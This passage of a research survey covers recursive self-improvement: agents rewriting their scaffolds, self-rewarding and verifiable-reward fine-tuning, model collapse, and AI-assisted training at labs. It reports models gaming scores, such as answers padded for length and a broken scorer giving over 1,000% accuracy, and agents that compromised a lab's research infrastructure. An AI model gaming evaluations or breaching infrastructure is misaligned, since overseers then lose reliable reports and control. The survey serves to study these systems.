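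The simple note matched or beat all three methods on accuracy in every setting, while using about two-thirds fewer tokens in total. Much of the checking was also unproductive. For Meta-Harness, 53% of the improvement cost went to versions that no later task used.

Such a comparison depends on how long the improved agent stays in use. With one model on the terminal tasks, Meta-Harness produced agents that needed about 340,000 fewer tokens per task than the agent with the note, but the search for them used 578 million tokens. The agents would have to run about 1,700 tasks to save as many tokens as the search used, and the series had 89. A company that runs millions of similar tasks could reasonably run the search, but the note is the better choice for anyone with a few hundred.

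Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, built ELITE, a system that improves a coding agent without using benchmark tasks. In each generation, the model reads the agent's code and proposes seven improvements. It builds each one separately on the same parent agent, and simple programs check that the results compile and run. The model then reads the working versions, decides which features fit together and writes them into one new agent. In one case, it combined a feature that read a command's complete output with one that reported whether the command had failed. If the new agent's tools and main loop work, it replaces the parent.

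The researchers compared ELITE with the DGM and HGM, starting all three from the same agent and the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They used 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, the software-engineering test. The figures are percentages of tasks solved, averaged over three runs of each system.

| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 |
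| DGM | 86.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 |
| HGM | 88.3 | 65.3 | 64.7 |
| ELITE | 85.6 | 73.3 | 69.3 |

The DGM and HGM chose their agents by scores on those same 60 Pro tasks, so the first column overstates their performance. On the other two benchmarks they ended up about where they had started, whereas ELITE improved on both. The DGM had transferred much better in its original experiment, perhaps because its starting agent scored 14.2% on Polyglot and lacked basic tools that would help with almost any program. Here the starting agent was already good, so there may have been fewer generally useful improvements left to make.

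ELITE's improvement process cost about $8 per run, compared with $45 for the DGM and $30 for HGM. The name "evaluation-free" is slightly misleading, because the process depends on checking that the code runs. Without those checks, the final score on Pro was 59.4%, a little below the starting agent's. The model also can't reliably tell from reading code whether a change helps. In one run that the researchers examined closely, two of the five accepted changes lowered the score.

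### Rewriting the rewriter

The Self-Taught Optimizer, or STOP, makes the improver itself the thing to improve. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, began with a short program that asks a language model for better versions of some other program, scores them and returns the best. They then gave this improver its own code as the program to work on:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

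Here Iₜ₋₁ is the current improver, which writes its own replacement, and L is the language model, whose weights don't change. The score û measures how good the programs are that an improver produces on a set of ordinary tasks.

The main task was a puzzle about strings of ten bits. Each string has a label indicating whether a hidden selection of its bits contains an odd number of ones, but some labels are wrong. A program has to work out the labels of new strings. The improvers got better on average over the first few rounds with GPT-4, but they got worse with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, an open model. Only 12% of the GPT-3.5 runs produced an improvement of 3% or more.

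The weaker model, GPT-3.5, scored 65% with the first improver, while GPT-4 scored 61%, partly because it tended to write complicated solutions that ran out of time. But a model can be good enough to benefit from a scaffold without being good enough to rewrite it, and GPT-3.5 had trouble rewriting the improver. One method it proposed was to replace pieces of text at random, with a small probability for each line. This often changed nothing in a short puzzle program, but it damaged the improver's longer code.

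One of GPT-4's improvers was also tested on five tasks that weren't used to develop it. On one of them, finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, its programs scored 75.1%, while the first improver's scored 21.2%. On another, the difference was only 1.5 points. Both improvers started from the same programs, so this is good evidence that the later one was better at improving ordinary programs. The researchers note that it might still be no better at improving itself.

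STOP also exposed errors in its own scoring. In one case, an improver returned predictions in an unexpected format, and the scoring program calculated an accuracy of over 1,000%.

The DGM's agent could not edit the hand-written instructions for turning logs into proposals. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed that restriction in *Hyperagents*, so the system can edit both the part that does tasks and the part that makes changes. They tested it on predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper and on writing the reward that trains a simulated robot. The score rose from 0 to 0.71 on the first task and from 0.06 to 0.37 on the second. When the part that makes changes had to stay the same, the scores reached only 0 and 0.21.

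The first agent scored zero because it gave its verdicts on papers in the wrong format, so part of the later gain came from getting the format right. A version of the DGM that people had adapted by hand to each task scored 0.59 and 0.35. Hyperagents scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The researchers then tested the improvers on a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They froze improvers that had developed on papers and robots and gave each 50 rounds to produce a better grader. The original improver typically made no progress, while the developed ones produced large gains. A further comparison showed that nearly all the benefit came from the part that makes changes. But the initial grader also scored zero because of its output format, so an improver that had learned to look for this problem would have a big advantage without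 knowing anything more about grading.

These systems differ in what they leave fixed:

| System | What it rewrites | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Simple note | One page of advice | The agent's code and the rule for revising the note |
| DGM | The agent's code, including its editing tools | The choice of parents, the instructions for proposals and the benchmark |
| AIDE² | The inner agent's code | The outer agent and the grading |
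| STOP | The improver's code | The scoring tasks and the order of steps |
| Hyperagents | The agent and the code that changes it | The scoring and, in the main experiments, the choice of parents |

STOP, Hyperagents and the 2.3-point advantage of the updated improver in MetaRSI provide some evidence that systems can write better improvers. The evidence is thin, because the AIDE² swap test ended in a tie and the Hyperagents result may partly reflect a formatting problem. A better improver is also only the first step towards compounding.

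### Whether frozen weights set a ceiling

All these systems leave the model's weights unchanged, which seems to limit how much they can improve. If no prompt or tool can get the model to produce a necessary step, changing the scaffold won't help, so the gains must eventually stop.

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, put this argument into mathematical form. They measure the quality of a system's work from 0 to 1 and write V*(W) for the best quality that weights W can reach with any scaffold the model can build. If V*(W) is 0.9 and the system starts at 0.6, its future gains can't total more than 0.3, which allows at most 30 improvements of 0.01 or more. For any fixed size, only a finite number of gains can be that large, so the gains have to shrink towards zero.

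But the same paper argues that this is less reassuring than it sounds, because the changes an agent can make successfully depend on its scaffold as well as its weights. Rewriting the scaffold might therefore make new changes possible. For example, an agent could write a script that runs tests in isolation, then use it in later rounds to check repairs that it couldn't check before. Gains might then grow for a while, say from 0.02 to 0.04 to 0.08, before the ceiling slowed them. A frozen model would guarantee "a ceiling eventually but not steady behavior on the way there".

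Companies often schedule safety tests around the training of a new model, but an agent can become more capable without it. ELITE raised the score of an established coding agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 from 71.7% to 83.3% on the SWE-bench Pro tasks without any training. An auditor who looked only for new weights would have had no reason to test the agent again.

The ceiling argument is valid but doesn't establish how high the ceiling is. Gains on any score with a maximum of 1 must eventually shrink, even if developers retrain the model every week. The claim about weights depends on V*(W), which Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues assume exists but nobody has measured. There is good evidence that the weights matter. The same DGM scaffold solved 33.0% of tasks with one model and 59.5% with another, and GPT-3.5 couldn't reliably improve a scaffold that GPT-4 could. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues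 also cite an experiment by Xue and Yang in which a model designed its own improvement process. That process worked better than the standard methods with a strong model and worse with a medium one.

However, a coding agent can write any program, including one that trains another model. With enough computing power, an agent with frozen weights might train a more capable successor and hand the work to it. If the successor counts as part of the scaffold, V*(W) could be so high that the ceiling has no practical importance. If training the successor counts as retraining, the ceiling applies only to systems that can't train models. None of the experiments described above included such training, although the DGM paper suggests it as a future step.

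The reply is also incomplete, because a higher score doesn't show that the agent can do tasks it couldn't do before. One of the DGM's improvements was to make several attempts at a task and pick the best, which can raise the score without giving the agent any new abilities. Better editing tools might give it new abilities, but the benchmark results don't separate the two effects.

To separate them, researchers would have to hold the weights fixed and count the tasks that an agent solves at least once in many attempts, before and after a change to the scaffold. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose this experiment, adding one feature at a time, but haven't run it. Their own data can't answer the question. When agents had four rounds to fix 55 software bugs, each round helped less than the one before, but the scaffold stayed the same and the bugs that remained were harder. In 401 real programming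 sessions, the amount of code changed also fell from one saved version to the next, but it fell in 9,395 sessions from before AI tools existed too.

So far, there is no sign that the gains grow with successive changes. In the ELITE run that the researchers examined closely, the first accepted change raised the score on SWE-bench Pro by 21.7 points, and the next four added a combined 5.0. With the stronger agent on Claude Opus 5.5, the first change added 1.6 points, the next two a combined 6.7 and the last three a combined 3.3. These gains are too irregular to show a trend, since 1.6 points is a single task out of 60. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues write that their results don't establish self-accelerating or unbounded improvement.

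The lasting gains are much better established because they carried over to new benchmarks and other models. They come mostly from work that a computer can check. Of the 45 self-improving systems that *MetaRSI / RSI2* surveyed, 69% improved against a target such as a test suite or an answer key. It is less clear how well an agent could rewrite itself for work where a good result is hard to recognise.

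## Fine-tuning on human or automatic feedback

People can often tell a good answer from a bad one even when they couldn't write a program to do it. Developers of chatbots turn such judgements into training. In feedback-driven fine-tuning, an existing model writes several answers to each of many prompts, and an evaluator scores them. A training program then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The updated model writes the answers for the next round. Because the change is in the weights, it remains whatever scaffold developers later put around the model.

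### Where the score comes from

To train on human preferences, developers ask raters which of two answers to the same prompt is better. They then train a reward model to give each answer a score, r, that predicts these choices. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

so if A scores one point higher, it should win 73% of comparisons. Developers then freeze the reward model and train the language model to get high scores from it. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, point out two limits of this method. Human ability may limit the feedback, and a frozen reward model doesn't improve along with the language model. The developers set the goal through their instructions to the raters, and they start the next round, often by collecting new comparisons.

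AI feedback replaces most of the human raters. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, developers write down principles, and a language model uses them to criticise and compare answers. Its choices then train the reward model. People still set the goal by writing the principles, and they decide when to run another round. But a round costs much less, because a model can compare answers far faster than people can. Yuan and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison in which AI and human feedback worked about equally well.

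For mathematics and code, a program can often score a model's answers. An answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the known solution or passes the tests, and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. People set the goal by choosing the problems and writing the tests, but once training starts, it can run for hundreds of rounds without them. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines one coding model that had gone through 832 updates on 12,000 programming problems.

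A common version of this method compares each answer with others to the same problem. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The program subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives each correct answer a score of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. These scores determine how strongly the update encourages or discourages each answer. If all eight attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

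A model can also score its own answers. Developers still write the grading instructions, but no rater, test or second model has to confirm the grades.

### STaR: training on reasoning that led to the right answer

An early loop of this kind, *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), used questions with known answers. The researchers gave GPT-J, a small open model, a few examples of step-by-step reasoning and had it answer thousands of questions in the same style. A program kept the reasoning that ended in the correct answer. The researchers then trained the original GPT-J on this reasoning, and the resulting model wrote the reasoning for the next round.

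In "STaR: Bootstrapping Reasoning With Reasoning", researchers showed the model the correct answer when it got a question wrong and asked for reasoning that led there. They then removed this hint from the training example, as if the model had found the solution unaided. Without hints, progress stops as soon as the model fails to solve any new problems, because the failures add nothing to the training data.

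The model got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right at the start, and reached 89.5% accuracy on addition after 16 rounds. Without hints, it generally did badly on sums of a given length until it could do sums one digit shorter, so one gain made the next possible. But the model needed some successes to begin with, and GPT-2 couldn't get started even on addition.

On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of common sense, accuracy rose from 36.6% to 68.8% without hints and 72.5% with them. A random guess is right 20% of the time, so some bad reasoning that reached the right answer got into the training data. Accuracy on school mathematics rose much less, from 3.1% to 10.1% after 36 rounds, and ten more rounds with hints brought it to only 10.7%.

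### A model that grades its own answers

STaR's answer key stays the same while the model improves. Yuan and colleagues wanted the evaluator to improve too, so they used one model to both write and grade answers. They trained Meta's open model Llama 2 70B on 3,200 examples of following instructions and 1,630 of grading answers. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded each answer three times on a five-point scale. Training made the answer with the highest average grade more likely and the one with the lowest less likely. The improved model wrote and graded the answers for the next round.

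The researchers measured how often GPT-4 chose each version's answers over GPT-4 Turbo's, and how often each version's grades matched human rankings of pairs of answers.

| Version | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|
| First, trained on the starting examples | 9.9% | 78.7% |
| Second | 15.4% | 80.4% |
| Third | 20.4% | 81.7% |

The grading improved without new human examples of grading. The process was therefore recursive, but the gains did not grow. The win rate rose by 5.4 points and then by 5.1, and agreement with people rose by 1.7 points and then by 1.3.

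Part of the higher win rate may also come from longer answers, which model judges tend to rate higher. The third version's answers were 2.3 times as long as the first's. In a small blind comparison, the researchers preferred the later versions, which suggests that the answers improved in more than length. But on the school mathematics test, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7% between the first and third versions. Yuan and colleagues ran only three versions and expected the effect to level off in practice.

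A later method, Meta-Rewarding, directly trains the model's grading, which had previously improved only as a side effect. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the same model answers prompts, grades the answers and then grades its own grading. The aim is to keep its grading from falling behind its answers as it trains.

### Self-play with invented problems

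STaR needs people to supply problems and answers. *Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a model that generates its own problems. The model proposes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to check that it works and gives the same output each time. That output serves as the answer key. The model practises predicting the output from the program and input, finding an input that gives a certain output, and writing a program that fits a set of examples. It gets the highest reward for proposing problems that it solves only rarely.

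"Zero" refers only to the training problems. The loop starts from a language model already trained on an enormous amount of human text, and the researchers chose the three kinds of exercise. The model chooses the next problem but doesn't decide what counts as solving it. The computer supplies information that the model can't make up, as the rules of Go did for AlphaZero, the game-playing program that learned from games against itself.

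In some newer methods, the model checks its own answers. In Self-Verified Distillation, which Chen and colleagues describe in their survey, a model receives questions without answers, writes solutions, checks them and trains on those it accepts. This improved results in mathematics, science and coding. But the survey also cites a study of models that work with images, in which rewarding consistent answers led the models to pay too little attention to the picture. A model can answer consistently by guessing what a typical picture would contain.

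### Models that write their own training updates

In all these loops, people choose how to turn scores into a weight update. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system that lets the model make part of this choice. The model reads new material and writes a "self-edit", which can contain training examples, settings for the training program or requests for other tools. The system trains a version of the model on each self-edit and tests the result. An outer loop of reinforcement learning then rewards the self-edits that worked.

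For a passage of text, a self-edit might restate the facts and spell out what follows from them. MIT EECS's *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge* contrasts this with putting the passage in the prompt, where the model loses the knowledge before the next conversation. Unlike STaR, SEAL improves how the model turns new material into training data. The researchers still designed the outer loop and the tests.

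Test-time training usually changes the weights for only one session, but Chen and colleagues also describe systems with a periodic "sleep" phase, which moves what the model has learned from its prompts into its long-term weights. The updated model may answer the next user before anyone has tested it, so a bad update can do harm sooner than one made in an ordinary training run.

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) had a model change its own weights without any training. They gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, access to its weights and to graded answers on mathematics problems. In each session of up to three hours, the model could write code that changed the weights, run itself up to 20 times and compare its answers with and without the change. Before the model decided whether to submit a change, a program tested the change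 on 256 problems that the model couldn't see. They then tested submitted changes on 490 other problems, of which the original model solved 57.2%.

| Session | What the model did | Change on the 490 problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Submitted a change | +0.5 points, possibly by chance |
| 2 | Submitted a change | +4.0 points |
| 3, 4, 7 | Found no change worth keeping | None |
| 5, 6 | Withdrew its change after the test | None |
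| 8 | Submitted a change | +6.6 points |

Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, wrongly says that the model improved for eight rounds in a row. Five of the eight sessions changed nothing. The statement in Fan and colleagues' paper that accuracy "only rises" is also easy to misread. Every session started from the original weights, so the change from session 8 replaced the one from session 2 and did not build on it. Three independent results would come out in rising order one time in six by chance. Fan and colleagues list running the edited model on itself as future work.

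The gains still matter because the model found and removed a fault in the way it worked, and the repair adds no computation to later answers. Many of its answers had repeated themselves until they hit the length limit. In session 8, the model raised one setting by 0.5 in 48 of its layers, which by its own account makes them forget earlier text faster. The share of answers cut off by the limit fell from 33.6% to 26.1%, which probably explains most of the improvement.

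In another test, the researchers overwrote part of a copy of the model with random numbers, which reduced its accuracy to zero. The undamaged model found the damaged part and restored the copy's accuracy to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the original. Smaller models failed at both tasks. The 9-billion-parameter model submitted a change to itself that lowered its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

### Why later rounds gain less

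Having a model grade its own answers helps only if judging is easier than generating. It often is. For example, models could check solutions to logical formulas much more easily than they could find them. But a model tends to miss some kinds of mistakes both when it writes answers and when it grades them.

Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right, 30% contain mistakes it can recognise, and 10% contain mistakes it can't. It rejects the answers with recognisable mistakes and trains on the rest. If it learns to write only the kinds of answer it accepted, 60 out of every 70 answers, or 86%, will be right. The other 14% will contain mistakes it can't recognise, up from 10%. In the next round, the model accepts everything it writes, so training corrects nothing. Further gains require a better judge, and even a capable judge can become less reliable when its instructions change. When Yuan and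 colleagues tried different grading instructions on one model, its agreement with human rankings was 65.1% with one set and 26.6% with another.

Even with a perfect checker, a model runs out of problems it can learn from. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a model on the same mathematics problems for 20 passes, with eight attempts at each problem per pass. The share of problems on which at least seven attempts succeeded rose from 16.0% to 64.3%, and the model had little left to gain from these. Problems on which every attempt fails don't help either, if the program scores each attempt against the group's average. The useful problems lie between these extremes, and they become fewer as the model improves, unless someone adds harder ones.

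In the same run, most of the benefit came early. Between passes 5 and 20, success on the training problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, but success on MATH-500, a set of problems not used in training, stayed at about 72%. On two harder sets, the average success rate for a single attempt rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%. The share of problems that the model solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

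That fall reflects a loss of variety. Training makes the model produce successful answers more often, so they receive still more reinforcement, and other correct approaches become rare. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) compared 16 answers to the same problem from a model before and after reinforcement learning, and found that the average number of different openings fell from 15.6 to 3.2. The loss matters for later rounds because an unusual approach that fails on current problems might be the only one that works on harder ones.

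A model can also learn to raise its score without writing better answers. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports three rounds of preference training with no penalty for length. By the third round, the model's answers were about three times as long as GPT-4's and contained meaningless repetition. Its raw win rate kept rising, but its length-corrected win rate was only 12%.

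Gains from a feedback loop can end abruptly. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) reports one loop in which a small Llama model judged its own answers, using the same prompts in every round. Its length-corrected win rate was 20.3% after the first round, 21.8% after the second and 16.9% after the third. The paper's own method also lost ground in its third round. The researchers suspect that fresh prompts would help, so these results don't show that every such loop must fail by the third round.

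### New abilities or more reliable ones

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers may teach a model something new, or it may only make the model more likely to use what it already knows. How far the method can go depends partly on which is true. Yue and colleagues tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

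Suppose a model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training raises the first rate to 80% but lowers the second to zero. With one attempt at each problem, average success rises from 11% to 40%, so the trained model is far more useful to someone who wants a single answer. With 256 attempts at each, however, the original model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model can solve only one.

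Yue and colleagues found that in mathematics, programming and questions about images, the trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one set of problems, a 32-billion-parameter model could solve about 9% more of them in 128 attempts before training than after it. The researchers read the original model's solutions to 25 very hard problems that it had answered correctly and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them, so lucky guesses don't explain the result. They concluded that the original model sets the limit on what this kind of training achieves.

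*Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports a similar overall loss but a more mixed result. After standard training, the model no longer solved 6.3% of the problems that the original model could solve, but it solved 5.4% that the original had not.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues object that a fall in pass@256 doesn't show that a model has learned nothing new. If one attempt in eight succeeds, 256 attempts are practically certain to include a success. More training on that problem can't improve its pass@256, but it can reduce variety and so make the model fail elsewhere. A larger number of losses could therefore hide a few new abilities. When they tracked individual problems, they found that some became solvable after the original model had failed them 256 times. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the original model's. A model can still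 learn from such problems if the training penalises wrong answers outright, without comparing them with the group's average.

Longer training may also matter. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites ProRL, a 2025 study, as arguing that prolonged reinforcement learning can make a model solve problems it previously couldn't solve even in a very large number of attempts.

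However, 256 failures don't prove that a model lacks an ability. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing all 256. Training might raise that tiny chance of success to a useful one, which would look like a new ability. For most purposes it would be one, since searching through thousands of answers is impractical, especially without a reliable checker.

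Studies of the models' internals also give mixed evidence. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were inactive early in training and active at the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed which answers a model gave but not how it represented arithmetic errors internally. These findings are compatible, because a model could learn to check its work without getting better at detecting arithmetic errors.

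*What RL Brings to Reasoning* offers some evidence that reinforcement learning gives a model new habits. The researchers let the original model write its answers but replaced a small share of its word choices with the trained model's. In one competition problem, the original model missed an overlap between two groups of solutions. With the replacements, it checked for the overlap and got the right answer. Making the original model favour its most probable answers did not consistently produce the same gain on competition problems.

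In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained models in three rounds. In each round, they found the problems at the edge of a model's ability, trained it on a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 of them, and then continued with reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the original models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. But the teacher's solutions added new information, and Yue and colleagues had already found that learning from a stronger model can extend what a model can solve. The result is therefore better evidence that reinforcement learning can build on a new approach than that it can discover one.

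Short standard runs seem mostly to make existing abilities more reliable, though they also seem to add a few new ones. Greater reliability can still improve results a lot. At the end of the run by Chen, Zheng and colleagues, the model solved 37.7% of the harder problems in one attempt and 70.6% when given 256 attempts, so its single-attempt success rate could have nearly doubled without any new ability. But if training could only make existing abilities more reliable, the gains would eventually reach a limit, even with a perfect checker.

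### Training on model output

A second dispute concerns the data. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new version on text generated by the previous one. The text got worse over the generations, and one passage that began with church architecture ended up as a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

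If one in every 100 sentences mentions a rare word, a model that learns from 100 sentences chosen at random has a 37% chance of never seeing that word. If the model then never writes it, later versions trained only on the model's output can't learn it. Over many generations, more and more rare things disappear, and errors in one version become training data for the next.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that model collapse depends on throwing the old data away. When they added each generation's output to the original data, the models stopped getting steadily worse. For a simple statistical model, they proved that the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each generation's output replaces the data, but that if the data accumulate, the added errors shrink as 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, and the total never exceeds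 about 1.64 times the first error. Shumailov and colleagues had also found much less damage when they kept 10% of the original data.

The reply is convincing about runaway decline, but a model can avoid decline without improving. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) shows that in some settings even a small share of poor synthetic data can stop a larger training set from producing a better model. The paper uses "collapse" to mean this loss of further progress, so its result doesn't contradict the proof that errors stay limited.

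Fine-tuning loops also differ from the original experiment because they select what to train on. A checker that rejects wrong answers adds information from outside the model and keeps many errors out of the next round. But it doesn't restore correct approaches that the model has stopped producing, which helps explain why variety can shrink even when every reward is accurate. STaR partly guards against drift by restarting from the original weights in every round, although the latest version of the model still generates the training examples.

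### What the next round inherits

The gains from fine-tuning persist, and in several of these loops they help produce the next gain. In STaR, each round produces a model that writes better training examples for the next. In Self-Rewarding Language Models, the model also gets better at judging answers. People usually still choose the number of answers per prompt, the rule for updating the weights and when to stop. SEAL lets the model choose some of the training settings, but within a fixed outer loop.

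Chen and colleagues cite a study of industrial practice that calls this limit "scientific amnesia". Developers repeatedly trained a model on new preferences, and the model kept what it had learned. But the process recorded nothing about how to improve the next round of training, so developers could repeat the first round's mistakes in the tenth.

Researchers could measure how much a better judge improves the next round of training. They would have the first and third versions of the self-rewarding model grade the same answers, train identical copies of one model on each set of grades, and compare the results. If the third version's grades produced a larger gain, the loop would have made the model better at training models as well as at answering users.

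The number of such rounds possible depends on the task. With a proof checker, a model can keep learning as long as it gets suitable problems and sometimes solves them. For advice, essays or research plans, the model may improve until neither it nor its raters can distinguish the better of two answers. More rounds would then train it on noise or on the judge's biases.

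## Training the next model with AI help

Fine-tuning a model preserves its size, its internal design and most of what it learned in its original training. To change those, developers have to train a successor. Retraining covers all of that work, from choosing a direction to deciding on a release. By late 2026, AI agents helped with nearly every step, but they did much more of the execution than of the decision-making.

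### From a plan to a released model

Researchers first decide roughly how large the next model will be, which new ideas to test and how to divide the company's chips. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how the company uses coding agents, people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. When OpenAI classified its agents' text by type of work, high-level planning made up a minimal share. This share may understate the agents' influence, because a one-page plan can direct a month of coding.

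The successor then needs data. The main training run uses an enormous collection of text and code, from which developers remove duplicates and junk. The data for later training includes problems with answers or tests. Agents can write the filters and produce new problems, and *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) lists dataset creation among the things AI can already do. Choosing data well seems to be harder. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found that this was one of the agents' main weaknesses, as the agents relied on small, hand-picked or artificial sets of examples. Staff still decide what the successor should be good at and which sources are allowed.

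Researchers test a new idea on small models first, because a failure at full size would waste months of computing. They train small models with and without the change, then larger ones to see whether the benefit holds. Agents write the code for these experiments, start them and summarise the results, and people choose which results justify a larger test. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, although the company also had much more computing power than when it began counting in January 2025.

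Ideas that survive go into the main training program, which has to spread the model over thousands of chips and keep them all busy. Research and infrastructure code was the agents' biggest job at OpenAI in January, and they have written more of it since. They are also good at finding out why something broke. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes how Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline at Anthropic, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix.

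During the main run, chips fail and the model's error can suddenly jump, so someone has to monitor the run. Agents increasingly do this, while people decide whether to pause the run or commit more chips to it.

The main run produces a model that can continue a text but isn't yet much use as an assistant or agent. Later training, with methods like those in the previous section, turns it into one. People choose which behaviour this training rewards, even when an AI does the grading. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with this stage for a smaller model, Luna, and had saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 81-page system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, doesn't mention this contribution.

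Evaluation comes next. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers resistance to misuse, answers about health, false statements, deception and how easily people can monitor the model, among other topics. Some of the tests use programs to simulate users. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, also tested the model. Staff then decide whether the results are good enough to release the model, and they may release it gradually. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations first and to paying subscribers over the following days.

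For recursive self-improvement, a model's internal release matters most. As soon as the company's researchers have the new model, they can use it to work on its successor, even if the public never gets access.

### Why a cycle takes so long

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that GPT-5.5 came at the end of a two-year research effort, The Decoder reported. OpenAI likewise credited "years of research" in *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of a later flagship. New models come out much more often than that, because laboratories work on several at once and one piece of research can serve many of them. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, followed GPT-6 Astra after about ten weeks. The time between releases is therefore a poor guide to how long an idea takes to get from research to a finished model.

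Part of the delay comes from steps that have to happen in order. Developers can't fine-tune a model before the main run has produced it, and they can't fully test it before they have fine-tuned it. Suppose a twelve-month cycle has six months for ideas, experiments and code, four for training and two for evaluation. If AI made the first six months of work ten times faster, the cycle would still take 6.6 months. Making that work a hundred times faster would save only about another two weeks.

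Even this is optimistic, because experiments also have to wait for chips. OpenRSI, a project that turns model development into tasks for AI research agents, lists a task in which a single run takes 18,432 hours on an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. The models trained in this task have at most about 2.5 billion weights, which is small by current standards. A laboratory with 1,000 of these chips could finish a run in about 18 hours, or nine runs a week. If a thousand agents each had an idea that needed such a run, somebody would have to choose which nine to test in the first week.

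Even if AI makes experiments smaller or training more efficient, the cycle won't necessarily get shorter, because a laboratory might use the saved compute to train a larger model instead of finishing early.

Safety measures can also delay a model. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August, it restricted GPT-6 Astra to more secure systems because of early evidence of critical hacking abilities. In the reinforcement-learning work OpenAI analysed, computing for models of Astra's class fell by a further 59.2% over the following week, while computing for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. The restrictions slowed work on Astra's class much more than research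 as a whole.

### How much agents finish unaided

In November, OpenAI estimated how often its agents complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures:

| Tasks that would take a person | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The rate varied widely with the kind of work. From 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded unaided in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code. This code runs a finished model quickly for many users at once. It also matters for training, because reinforcement learning requires the model to generate a huge number of answers.

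OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so better models may not account for the whole increase. Given the success rates for the two kinds of work, the overall rate would be 52% if half of all tasks were monitoring and half were serving code. If researchers learned to delegate four monitoring tasks for every serving task, it would rise to 68% with the same model. The laboratory would still benefit, but the gain would come from people learning what to delegate.

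A 46% success rate is also much more useful to a person than to an AI working alone. A researcher can repair a failed task, reassign it or do it by hand, but an agent running a whole project has to complete one task after another. If five tasks each have an independent 46% chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is about 2%. At March's rate of 23%, it would have been 0.06%. Agents that can't repair their own failures are therefore still far from running long projects, but doubling the success rate on single tasks makes five successes in a row 32 times as likely.

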